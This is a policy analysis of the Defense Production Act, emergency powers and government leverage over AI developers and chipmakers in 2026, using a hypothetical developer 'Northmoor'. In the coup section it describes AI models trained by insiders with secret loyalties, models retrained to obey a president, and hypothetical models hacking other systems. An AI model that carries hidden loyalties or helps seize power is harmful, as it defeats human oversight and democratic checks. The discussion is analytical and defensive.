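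Agencies also have to give their real reasons. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the official explanation was "contrived". Judges normally look only at the documents an agency provides, but they can demand more if there is evidence of bad faith. A judge recently did so in a dispute over environmental permits for an oil pipeline, after finding signs that officials had rushed the review to reach a result they wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Produce Sable Pipeline Correspondence*.

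Due process normally gives a company notice and a chance to respond before it loses its property, but in an emergency the hearing can come later. In *Bowles v. Willingham* (1944), the Supreme Court let officials set wartime rents without hearing landlords first, partly because the landlords could go to court afterwards. Northmoor could accept that rule for a data centre and still object to it for model weights, because a later hearing can restore lost rent but can't make disclosed weights secret again.

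### What judges do in practice

Judges often defer to the government on national security. To get a court order blocking the government while a case continues, a company must show that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that its interests and the public's outweigh the government's. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), where it lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar even though the sonar might injure whales. The Court thought the lower courts had given too little weight to naval officers' statements about training.

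On March 13, 2026, the Energy Department used the Defense Production Act to order Sable Offshore, an oil company, to restart an oilfield and pipeline in California (Department of Energy, *Secretary Wright Directs Sable Offshore to Restore the Santa Ynez Unit*, 2026). The Justice Department had issued a legal opinion in support a few days earlier (Dodge and Tucker, *Trump Wields Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels*, 2026). On August 19, a federal judge, Stephen Wilson, refused California's request to block the restart and found that the Act can override state law. *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* (Goldberg, 2026) reported that the ruling would not settle the dispute. If other courts agree with Wilson, an order to an AI developer might also override state AI laws. But Sable wanted to restart the pipeline, so the case is only weak evidence of how a judge would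 treat a company that refused.

Judicial deference has limits. *California judge restricts offshore oil company despite Trump administration intervention* (Baustin, 2026) reports that in April a state judge ruled that the same federal order did not lift her earlier injunction against the pipeline. On August 6 a federal court in Oregon blocked a Pentagon freeze on reviews of wind farms because the freeze broke clear deadlines in the law, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court blocks Trump administration’s freeze on affordable wind energy* (2026). The Pentagon loses more easily when a judge can check whether it met a deadline than when the judge has to second-guess a military need.

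*Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft* (2026), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that judges should review presidents' economic measures more strictly. According to the note, presidents promote these measures to the public as help for American industry, then defend them in court as foreign affairs. Judicial deference encourages this because describing a measure as foreign affairs makes it harder to challenge.

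#### Time and secrecy

The cases of 2026 give a rough idea of how long relief takes. Anthropic won its first court order 17 days after it sued, while the wind industry waited 67 days. The broadest tariffs stayed in force for 324 days because the lower courts suspended their own rulings against them during the appeal. Importers such as Nintendo then sued to get their money back with interest, but Northmoor could not recover its secrecy that way.

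A temporary restraining order is faster. It normally lasts no more than 14 days, but that could be enough to keep the weights at Northmoor until a fuller hearing. A judge reluctant to obstruct the Pentagon could let it use the model on Northmoor's servers but forbid copying. If officials already had a copy, the judge could order them to seal it or give the decryption keys to a neutral expert. These orders are more useful than a later order to delete the weights, since by then the Pentagon might have made further copies or used the model's answers to train its own model.

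Until a judge acts, complying under protest spares the company's executives the risk of prosecution. It should also help the company get compensation, because a court may decide that a company that handed over its weights after an informal phone call did so voluntarily and is owed nothing. Northmoor should therefore ask for a written order that names the legal power behind it, and object in writing before it complies.

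Secrecy helps the government in court because a judge can read classified evidence without showing it to the company's lawyers, and the government can sometimes keep evidence out of the case by claiming that it is a state secret. That would make an improper motive hard to prove. Anthropic had an unusually easy task because the president and the defence secretary had attacked it in public posts, but a more discreet administration would leave much less evidence of its motives.

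### The five degrees, from firmest to weakest

The ranking below assumes peacetime, an order under the Defense Production Act, and a company that objects. It differs slightly from the sequence of the scale.

1. **Serve the government first (degree 2).** Congress granted this power in plain words, and officials have used it for decades. The company sells its usual product at its usual price, so there is little to compensate and no new speech to compel.
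2. **Report information (degree 1).** This intrudes less than a priority order, and the text of section 705 is broad. It comes second because the government has to connect the questions to the defence industry.
3. **Supply on the government's terms (degree 3).** The allocation power gives the government a real argument, and *FAIR* weakens the objection about speech. But no court has decided whether an allocation can rewrite a seller's contract.
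4. **Make something new (degree 4).** Title I does not clearly cover products that a company has never sold, and the major questions doctrine would count against the government with at least some justices. The company could also raise the First Amendment, and the engineers could leave.
5. **Surrender property or control (degree 5).** The Act no longer contains an express power to take property, and *Youngstown* stops a president from simply relying on the Constitution instead. A permanent transfer of the weights is the weakest claim of all, because a court could not reliably reverse it. In a war, the temporary seizure of a data centre would rank above forced retraining, since other laws expressly allow the seizure of plants.

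## April to December 2026: wider uses of the Act and the bill to narrow it

After its dispute with Anthropic, the administration mostly used the Defense Production Act without compelling anyone. It spent money under Title III, and the Pentagon planned agreements that companies could refuse. In November, however, the Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Act as a threat again, this time against the chip company Nvidia. Congress was meanwhile considering H.R. 7688, a bill usually described as narrowing the president's compulsory powers, though its text probably narrows them less than that description suggests.

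### Money for energy and munitions

On April 20, 2026, President Trump issued five findings under Title III. They covered coal and power plants, the electricity grid, petroleum, natural gas, and large energy projects, and allowed the government to support production with purchases and subsidies. Congress normally has to pass a law before such support for a single industrial shortage can exceed $50 million. The president can waive that rule in a national emergency or to avert a severe shortage, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Trump did so in all five findings. President Biden used the same waiver in 2023.

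OpenOMB's *Defense Production Act*, a record of spending approvals by the White House budget office, shows the Energy Department's money under the Act rising from $500 million to $910 million. It lists a 2025 budget law as the source of the first $500 million and cites the April findings and the energy emergency that Trump declared on his first day back in office.

For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion under the Act, including $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. Congress had provided at least $13.1 billion in total since fiscal 2020. The Pentagon will have to wait for most of the increase, because the stopgap funding law holds most programmes at 2026 levels until December 11. The law also bars the department from starting production of new items (Smith 2026, *New CR Blocks New Defense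 Production Starts*).

The Research Service's August overview of recent uses mentions no order to an AI developer or a cloud company. This is weak evidence that nobody received one, because the overview also leaves out Hegseth's threat against Anthropic, and because a rated order for computing time would look much like any other purchase.

### Agreements between competitors

In June the administration issued a finding on munitions and supply chains, and the Pentagon planned to use voluntary agreements. These agreements give competing companies a defence against antitrust cases if they cooperate under an approved plan.

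Before an agreement is approved, the president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for the president, must find conditions that may directly threaten the national defence. The attorney general must then consult the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and conclude that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. A company loses its antitrust defence if it used the agreement in order to break antitrust law. These rules should catch ordinary price-fixing, but they are a weaker check on a president who wants companies to combine, because the attorney general works for the president.

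AI developers could use such an agreement to warn one another about attempts to steal model weights, which few people would object to. They could also use one to pool compute for a defence project, which might leave any developer outside the group far behind. No company has to join, but companies may find it hard to decline an invitation from a department that can also issue compulsory orders.

### Nvidia's chief executive

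Nvidia designs the chips that many AI developers depend on. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, 2026. The board insisted that it was not considering his return, but reinstated him on November 23.

The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and others had discussed whether they could use the threat of the Defense Production Act as leverage over the board. The Post also named Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, as taking part. One unnamed official suggested that the government could use the law to make Nvidia devote more of its output to military work, at a cost to its profits.

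The Pentagon denied all of this. *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026) quotes a department official who said the discussions "never happened" and that Hegseth, Feinberg and Michael had made no such proposal. The official was also unnamed, so both the original account and the denial rest on anonymous sources.

The government clearly pressed for Huang's return. Trump said he had been in touch with the board and had "convinced them". The board said it had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" before deciding that Huang's return carried no security risk, and senators from both parties asked who had provided that input. Whether anyone at the Pentagon discussed the Act is still disputed. Even the Post's account, as Cook relays it, describes a conversation among officials and does not say that anyone delivered the threat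 to Nvidia.

The Act would not have let the government choose Nvidia's chief executive. Title I applies to contracts and orders, and to the allocation of materials, services and facilities, but expressly excludes employment contracts. Appointing a chief executive is an internal decision that directors make under state company law, so it falls outside Title I. Title VII would let officials demand information about Huang's departure if they could connect it to the defence industry, but would not let them reverse it.

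Title III might let the government gain influence over a company by buying its shares and voting them. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earth mining company, which positioned it to become the largest shareholder. The company's filings cite section 303, although that section does not mention buying shares. The method would hardly work on Nvidia. If Nvidia is worth $5 trillion, a 1 percent stake costs $50 billion, well above the Pentagon's whole request under the Act for 2027.

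The obvious remaining threat was priority orders, but it would have been fairly weak. Suppose the Pentagon ordered 100,000 chips at a regular price of $30,000 each. Nvidia would have to deliver them before filling unrated orders, but it would still receive the full $3 billion. Customers whose orders were delayed would bear most of the harm. To cut deeply into Nvidia's profits, the government would have to order unusual military products with low margins, and Nvidia could reply that it does not supply them.

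An allocation that restricted Nvidia's civilian sales would hurt much more. The government would have to justify it as a last resort, and a judge might ask why the need arose just as the board was choosing a chief executive.

### What H.R. 7688 changes

Representative Warren Davidson, a Republican, introduced the DPA Modernization Act with two other Republicans and two Democrats on February 25, 2026. That was the day after Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, though work on a bill this long must have begun well before then. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill on April 15 by 41 votes to 0.

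The Research Service describes the bill as limiting Title I to three situations: a national emergency declared by the president, a natural disaster declared under the main federal disaster law, and a public health emergency. But the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) places this condition in section 101(b) of the existing Act, which restricts only one use of Title I. With the amendment inserted, the president could not control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless:

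1. the president found that the material was scarce and essential to national defence
2. the president found that the defence need could not otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market
3. the government was using the power to address one of the three kinds of declared emergency.

The first two conditions are already law, and the bill adds the third to the same sentence. An ordinary rated order does not control general distribution, so on a plain reading it would not require an emergency. The Pentagon could keep placing rated orders for aircraft parts in peacetime, and could also place one for time on an AI model.

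The Act supports this reading by requiring Title I rules for non-emergency conditions as well as emergencies. The bill keeps that requirement, which would make little sense if Title I worked only in emergencies. A court might still consider evidence that members of Congress meant to limit the whole title, but the government would have the stronger argument.

Some of the bill's other changes would affect every order under Title I. The president must now deem an order "necessary or appropriate" for national defence, and the bill would delete "or appropriate". It would also raise the maximum fine for disobeying an order tenfold, to $100,000.

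Controls on general distribution could last no more than a year. The president could extend them by up to 180 days after personally reporting to Congress that the extension was essential. The administration's order reserving battery and tungsten scrap for American buyers runs for exactly a year, so it would be within the limit.

One change in the bill would expand the government's power by letting agencies "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies under Title I. An AI developer's best grounds for refusing an order, such as the rule about items it does not supply, are in Commerce's regulations, not the Act itself. If AI models count as critical technologies, an agency might try to waive those rules. The developer could answer that the waiver is meant to speed up purchases, not change what the government can demand. The Research Service points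 out that a similar waiver elsewhere in the bill does not define "relevant".

The bill would also make the Act's use easier to track. Each agency with delegated powers would send the Defense Production Act Committee, a group of senior officials that coordinates the Act's use, an annual report listing all its actions under Titles I and III. The committee would build a dashboard of these actions, and a new subcommittee would study emerging technologies, including AI. But the director of the White House budget office would run the committee and the national security adviser would chair it without a vote, which would concentrate supervision of the Act among officials close to the president.

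### How much an emergency requirement would limit a president

If the Research Service is right, every Title I order would need a declared emergency. Two of the three conditions depend partly on someone besides the president. A governor normally has to request a federal disaster declaration, and the health secretary, a presidential appointee, decides whether there is a public health emergency. The president can declare a national emergency alone.

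A president might be able to rely on an existing emergency instead of declaring a new one. Dozens are in force at any time, most of them supporting sanctions on foreigners. Presidents have repeatedly renewed the emergencies that President Bush declared after the September 11, 2001, attacks and that President Obama declared in 2015 over cyberattacks. If a foreign power hacked the electricity grid, a president who wanted priority access to Northmoor's model could probably use the cyberattack emergency. Trump's energy emergency would also have covered the March 2026 order to restart the California oilfield.

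Congress voted twice in 2019 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. Judges have also been very reluctant to decide whether an emergency is real.

Courts may be willing to decide whether an order has anything to do with the emergency. H.R. 7688 would require the government to use its powers "to address" the emergency. Similarly, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president use its powers only to "deal with" a declared threat. In May 2025 the Court of International Trade held that Trump's tariffs over drug trafficking failed this test, because pressuring a foreign government did not deal directly with the drugs. Higher courts decided the tariff cases on other grounds, so the question remains unsettled. If courts applied the same reasoning to Title I, a president could not easily use chip orders as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

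As a public record, a declaration would also make it harder to give a developer an unannounced order and invent the reason later, but it would do little to stop a president willing to make the case in public.

### The bill applied to Anthropic and Nvidia

The difference between the two readings of H.R. 7688 matters for most orders the government might have sent to Anthropic or Nvidia.

| Government action | Under the present Act | Under the bill's text | If the Research Service is right |
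|---|---|---|---|
| Priority access to Claude | The president must deem it necessary or appropriate | The president must deem it necessary | A declared emergency is also required |
| Claude without the two usage restrictions | Untested | Still untested, and an agency might waive some of the company's protections | A declared emergency is also required |
| Priority order for Nvidia chips | The president must deem it necessary or appropriate | The president must deem it necessary | A declared emergency is also required |
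| Control of all civilian sales of Nvidia chips | Findings of scarcity and hardship | The same findings, a declared emergency and a one-year limit | The same as under the bill's text |
| Choice of Nvidia's chief executive | No power | No power | No power |

For Anthropic, the deletion of "or appropriate" might have mattered more than an emergency requirement. Because the Pentagon had other AI suppliers, a president would have found it harder to justify an order for Claude as necessary than as appropriate. Judges would probably have deferred to the president's view, so the deletion would have helped the company only modestly.

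Under the bill, the president could still allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president deemed necessary. The bill's changes to Title I do not address whether those conditions can override a seller's contract terms, which is the question at the centre of that dispute. Congress could settle this fairly easily by stating whether an order may remove usage restrictions or require a company to retrain a model.

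In the Nvidia case, the bill would have done almost nothing about the threat that the Post described. Officials can discuss a possible order in private without making any finding, and the new reports would list agencies' actions but not their threats. If the government had issued an order, the bill would have given the company somewhat better arguments against it.

The bill does more to restrict share purchases. The government could not use the Act to acquire shares if doing so would give it 15 percent or more of a company, and it could buy them only if the company was unable to raise money privately on reasonable terms. Nvidia would not meet the second condition, and neither would an AI developer that investors were eager to fund. But a law that limits share purchases would also make it much clearer that the Act allows them.

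The bill would also bar companies from receiving Title III support if the president, vice president, committee members or their close relatives owned at least 20 percent of the company. This ban would not apply to Title I, so a president could still use an allocation to send scarce chips to a developer partly owned by a relative, unless another law prevented it.

### When the Act expires

The Act's main powers, including Title I, lapsed in October 2025 during the government shutdown, and Congress restored them in November. Hegseth could not have used Title I to back his threat during the lapse.

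Section 2004 of the stopgap law extends the Act to December 11, 2026, according to the text in Congress's official record, so the Act did not lapse again on September 30. The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 on August 8, and the House passed it 370 to 48 on September 1.

Four sections have no expiry date:

- Section 104 forbids the use of the Act to impose wage or price controls without approval from Congress, and restricts its use for chemical and biological weapons.
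- Section 707 protects companies from damages for complying with an order.
- Section 708 allows voluntary agreements.
- Section 721 provides for government review of foreign investments.

If Congress missed the December deadline, the Pentagon could still bring competitors together under a voluntary agreement, but it could not place new rated orders under Title I. Companies would keep their protection for orders they had already filled. The priority and seizure powers in the Selective Service Act would remain, because they do not depend on the Defense Production Act.

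H.R. 7688 would extend the Act to September 30, 2031. No senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August, so its supporters' best chance was to attach it to the annual defence authorisation bill. Davidson (2026) proposed adding the DPA Modernization Act to the House version in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Nine days later, French Hill, who chairs the committee that had approved H.R. 7688 unanimously, proposed a much simpler alternative in a second *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Hill, 2026), which would change "2026" to "2031" in the expiry clause and leave Title I alone.

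The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212. Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* reported that members had added a renewal of the Act through 2031. That description fits either proposal, but the two differ greatly because Hill's version contains none of the new limits. Because of the stopgap law, if Congress now changed only the year, the Act would expire on December 11, 2031.

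The Senate was further behind. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with a version from the Senate Armed Services Committee. On December 7, four days before the deadline, negotiators had not reached a funding deal, according to *BGOV Budget* (Cohen, 2026). A congressman expected the text of both the funding and defence bills that day, and the Senate had scheduled a procedural vote for the evening. If the final text contains an extension to 2031 with no other changes, whoever wins the 2028 presidential election will inherit Title I as it stands today.

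## Safeguard against private power or route to executive power

People who debate emergency powers over AI mostly disagree about whom to fear more, the executives who run the AI companies or the president who could give them orders. The disagreement does not follow party lines. In 2026, people on both the left and the right called for the government to own part or all of the leading AI companies.

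### The case for emergency authority

A developer has access to a new model before the public does and decides when to release it. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that in spring 2026 Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release. That decision may well have been right, but the people who made it were not elected, and no official had a clear legal power to stop them from releasing the model immediately.

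The companies' internal checks are fairly weak. A board should supervise its chief executive, but OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and could not keep him out. If employees resign, the project continues without them. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) mentions Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, responded that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

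A company that shares these worries still has a reason to continue, because its rivals might not stop. A government can stop them all at once. It also has to act quickly, because the smallest cluster covered by Biden's reporting rules could finish the smallest training run they covered in about a month. A bill introduced when the run began would probably still be in committee at that point.

This is a good argument for a power to stop a project, but a much weaker one for a power to take it over. If Northmoor's new model starts breaking into other companies' systems during a test, an order to switch off the cluster ends the immediate danger without anyone in the government needing a copy of the weights. A president could still abuse a stop order by halting Northmoor and letting a friendly rival carry on, so the order would be safer if it applied to every model that met a written standard.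 Title I is poorly suited to stopping projects because Congress wrote it to get things produced.

The argument for taking control depends on a different emergency, such as an attack that only Northmoor's model can help to repel, or a chief executive who plans to use the model to seize power. Opponents of emergency powers can answer that conspiracy is already a crime, and that the FBI can get a warrant without an emergency declaration. That answer holds if the FBI learns of the plot in time, but it is less convincing if the plot consists of a few lines in a training file that only three people have read.

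### Who called for public ownership in 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, proposed that the government own half of each large AI company. Ackerman, a journalist also on the left, wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act to confiscate the companies without paying their owners. Some of his readers had assumed he meant a bailout, because France paid shareholders huge sums when it nationalised companies in the 1980s.

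The Act can't do what Ackerman wants, because it no longer has an express seizure power and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. Congress could authorise a purchase, but confiscation without payment would probably need a constitutional amendment.

President Trump wanted something smaller than Sanders did. He had already given the government stakes in US Steel and Intel, and in June 2026 he said that stakes in AI companies "could be given to the American public". The next month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government a 5 percent stake to ease political pressure. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) cites a value of about $42.6 billion for that stake, based on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March. At that valuation, the half of OpenAI that Sanders proposed taking would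 be worth $426 billion.

In an R Street Institute essay, Adam Thierer rejects both outright government ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and equity stakes or profit-sharing deals, which he calls "soft". He argues that under either, officials would end up deciding which companies deserve support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses are acceptable. He would rather use broad taxes to share the wealth and general regulations to deal with the risks.

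Thierer's objection is strong when the government is both regulator and shareholder. If the government holds $42.6 billion of OpenAI, a safety rule that cuts the company's value by a tenth costs the Treasury $4.26 billion on paper, while applying the same rule to a rival might make the Treasury money. But his alternatives are slow, and a tax does nothing about a model that is dangerous this week. His wider argument, that government control would reduce competition and innovation, will also not persuade someone who thinks AI companies already compete too hard.

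None of these proposals does much about concentrated power without a decision on who votes the shares. A 5 percent stake without votes would give the public income but leave the chief executive in charge. A 50 percent stake voted by the Treasury secretary would give the president's appointee a veto over the board. Putting the same shares in a fund whose trustees served long, fixed terms would check both the chief executive and the president, though courts have recently been skeptical of limits on a president's power to dismiss officials.

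### The case against: help that cannot refuse

A ruler who wants to break the law needs other people's help. This mattered in South Korea on December 3, 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. and sent troops to the National Assembly. Staff blocked the doors with furniture. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done so. At about 1 a.m., 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon complied a few hours later.

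In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the soldiers and officials who might refuse. They worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, and systems with a secret loyalty that an insider has trained into them. They also worry that a small group could have sole access to models far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

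An emergency order could help bring about each of these. If officials seize Northmoor's best model and forbid the company to use it, only the president's staff have access to it. They can also make the model obey the president first by ordering Northmoor to retrain it. If they classify the whole arrangement, it becomes very hard for anyone to check what the retraining did.

AI will not soon replace a whole army, but it may replace clerks. After a failed coup in 2016, Turkey's government used emergency decrees to dismiss more than 140,000 people from their jobs and close 1,500 civil groups (Good Authority, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy*, 2019). People had to compile the lists of whom to dismiss and what to close. A model that can read millions of messages and sort people by opinion would make such a purge faster, and fewer officials would know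 about it beforehand.

After President Trump lost the 2020 election, one of his lawyers urged him to seize voting machines under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and he seriously considered it, according to Goitein's *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025). He didn't do it, and the law would not have allowed it. Seizing model weights to win a political fight would be harder to spot, since nobody would see equipment being taken away.

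The coup research also supports the case for government powers, though, because Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about company leaders as well as heads of state. A developer's own staff are probably best placed to hide a loyalty in a model. If a company sold the army a model with a hidden loyalty, an official with the power to inspect the model would be a safeguard. The remedies they propose, which apply to both companies and governments, are rules against models helping anyone to seize power illegitimately, checks for secret loyalties, and access to the most capable systems for several independent bodies.

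A supporter of emergency authority could also argue that a president can get a powerful model without it, because the Pentagon can buy one from a willing developer, as it did from OpenAI when Anthropic refused. One developer's refusal therefore offers little protection. Refusal by all the leading developers would offer much more, but that is also when a president would be most tempted to compel one of them.

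### Do emergencies damage democracies?

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) gives the best-known statistical estimate. It studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

Their measure of erosion comes from V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that combines the judgments of more than 3,000 country experts. The two researchers described an earlier version of the study in Good Authority. Their data contained 54 cases in which a democracy declined substantially or broke down. They matched these with records of declared emergencies from two sources and adjusted for other influences on democracy, such as economic development and inequality. When a serious decline coincided with an emergency, the democracy collapsed in 86 percent of cases.

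A small risk that rises by 75 percent is still fairly small. If a democracy normally had a 2 percent chance of serious decline each year, the chance under an emergency would be 3.5 percent. But the risk adds up if the emergency never ends. Over ten years, the chance of serious decline would be about 30 percent instead of 18.

The exact size of the effect is also less certain than it looks. In the first edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), the increase was 59 percent for the same number of democracies over the same years. The direction of the effect is the same in both editions, but the 16-point jump between them suggests that the estimate depends a good deal on choices about data or method.

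It is much harder to say whether emergencies cause the decline. At least three things could produce the same pattern:

- The emergency gives a leader new powers, and the leader uses them against opponents, courts or the press.
- A war or an uprising damages democracy and also leads to an emergency declaration, which adds little harm of its own.
- A leader who already intends to weaken democracy declares an emergency as one step among many.

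Lührmann and Rooney's titles reflect the difficulty of telling whether emergencies are a symptom or a cause. The 2019 edition compared emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom of a serious illness and may also make the illness worse. The 2020 title suggests something closer to a cause. But adjusting for income and inequality cannot remove the effect of a leader's intentions, which nobody can measure well.

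Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* found that in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018, emergencies declared over domestic events that people had caused were associated with democratic decline, but those declared over natural disasters were not. Since both kinds can give governments extra power, the politics around an emergency seem to matter more than the power itself, although governments may also take milder powers after a flood than after a riot. Peltz found less abuse where the highest court was independent, where opposition parties could investigate, and where the emergency rules were designed in certain ways. An AI emergency would probably be the more dangerous kind, since people would have caused it and would disagree about who was to blame.

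Evidence from natural disasters gives little support to the idea that broad emergency powers save lives, which might otherwise justify their political risk. *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) compared countries' emergency constitutions and found that the more advantages they gave the executive, the more people died in natural disasters of similar severity. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected this, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. The finding is only a correlation, and a flood is not much like a runaway AI model, but it counts against the assumption that governments respond better when they have more freedom to act.

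Case studies are vivid but provide weaker evidence. The Israel Democracy Institute examined South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, all places where democracy declined, so the comparison cannot show how many emergencies pass harmlessly. Its account of India is still relevant to Title I. India's government issued so many presidential orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree. A count of declared emergencies would include neither those orders nor an order under Title I.

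### The American record

American national emergencies are mostly much milder than Turkey's and do not suspend constitutional rights. Goitein, of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that favours tighter limits on presidents, counts 137 statutory powers that a declaration can make available. But she found surprisingly little abuse before 2019. Apart from declarations used for sanctions and similar foreign economic measures, presidents had made only five, all after sudden events such as the September 11 attacks.

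President Trump declared an emergency to build a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. President Biden then tried to use emergency powers to cancel student debt, but the Supreme Court stopped him. Trump declared nine emergencies in the first eight months of his second term. The average from 1981 to early 2025 was about seven every four years, according to The Spokesman-Review (2025).

Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, counted emergency orders instead of declarations, again leaving out the sanctions law. Trump issued roughly as many in one year as any earlier president did in a whole presidency. The count includes only orders and proclamations that contain the word "emergency" or "emergencies", so it misses actions by agencies and could include orders that mention the word but do little. Such orders alone could not explain so large an increase.

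Emergencies also tend to last. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* begins with one that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979, which Trump renewed in November 2025. Another Iran emergency, from 1980, seems never to have been renewed or ended. A third emergency lapsed by accident for two months in 2018 because President Obama had renewed it a little early and the next renewal came late. It seems to have been little needed during the lapse, since the president just renewed it again.

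Congress has found it hard to end emergencies. It could do so without the president's signature until 1983, when the Supreme Court ruled against such legislative vetoes. Since then, the president has been able to veto a resolution ending an emergency, and 146 of the 435 members of a full House have been enough to block an override. Any member is supposed to be able to force a vote on ending an emergency, but by October 2025 House leaders had used procedural rules to block every attempt against Trump's new declarations.

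Courts have been more willing to limit what presidents do under an emergency declaration than to question the declaration itself. Diamond estimates that nearly 100 powers have no real condition except that an emergency exists. The waiver of spending limits under Title III of the Defense Production Act is one of them. For these powers, a judge who will not consider whether the emergency is real may have nothing left to review.

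### Threats that never become orders

None of these counts include threats. This is a serious gap for AI developers, since the two most important episodes of 2026 were a threat to Anthropic that ended in a different penalty from the one threatened, and a disputed report that officials had discussed threatening Nvidia.

A threat can work even when the law behind it is weak. Imagine that an official telephones Northmoor and mentions that the Pentagon is thinking about an order to remove the ban on hacking. The chief executive makes some guesses. There is a 30 percent chance that the order will come. Fighting it would cost $100 million in legal fees and lost business, whatever the outcome. Northmoor has a 40 percent chance of losing, which would cost another $500 million. The expected cost of refusing, in millions, is:

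0.3 × ($100 + 0.4 × $500) = $90

If dropping the clause would cost Northmoor $60 million, mostly because some engineers would leave, the company drops it even though it would probably win in court and the order would probably never come.

If Congress had plainly forbidden such orders, Northmoor would be sure to win. Its expected cost of refusing would fall to $30 million, and it would keep its clause. Unclear law therefore helps the official who makes the threat. That is one reason to doubt that Congress can safely leave the hard questions about Title I to the courts.

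Some companies will give way before the government asks. After watching what happened to Anthropic, a smaller developer might never put a restriction in its contract. OpenAI's reported offer of a 5 percent stake may be another example, though the company may also have seen some advantage in having the government as a shareholder. These concessions can't be counted reliably, because companies have good reason to describe them as their own idea.

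A president can threaten to use an emergency power that doesn't exist. In August 2025 Trump took control of the police in Washington, D.C., under a law that limits such control to 30 days unless Congress extends it. As the deadline approached, he said he would declare a national emergency to keep control. Goitein points out that none of the 137 powers available in a national emergency covers the city's police. The mayor had meanwhile ordered continued cooperation with federal forces, and Trump let his control lapse. It is not known how much the threat contributed.

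Courts seldom review informal government pressure on companies. A company usually can't sue until it receives an actual order, and if it has agreed to the government's demands, it no longer has a dispute. Those who sue tend to be third parties. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor notices that mentioned possible prosecution. The distributor stopped selling the books, and the publishers sued and won. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association sue a New York official who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop it.

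These cases would help an AI developer if the threat was meant to punish or suppress speech, but less if the official wanted only a lower price or faster delivery. A third party also has to prove that the threat caused its harm. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), states and social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Court held that they lacked standing because they had not shown that the pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to harm them. A journalist who suspected that Northmoor's model had been used to help watch her would have the same problem, and would first have to find out what had happened.

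When an official threatens a company by telephone, there is no order to report to Congress, so Congress learns about the threat from newspapers. The company may not want to tell anyone, particularly if it hopes for a government contract. Hegseth's ultimatum was unusual because it became public within days.

Informal pressure is sometimes the best option, so banning informal requests would be foolish. If Northmoor's model is attacking a hospital's computers, a call from the White House could get it switched off in minutes, without setting a precedent or giving the government anything it could keep. Requiring officials to write down any mention of a compulsory power and send the note to an inspector general within a day would take almost no effort.

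### A vote and an expiry date

The *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would end a national emergency after 30 days unless both chambers voted to approve it, so Congress would have to vote to continue an emergency rather than to end one. The president would have to publish the specific powers he or she meant to use, and Congress could strike individual ones. If Congress did not approve the emergency, the president could not declare another over the same circumstances for the rest of that term.

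The ARTICLE ONE Act has support from both parties. Steve Cohen, a Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Republican, reintroduced it on August 20, 2026, and a House committee passed an earlier version in 2024, according to *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act Requiring Congressional Approval* (Office of Congressman Steve Cohen, 2026).

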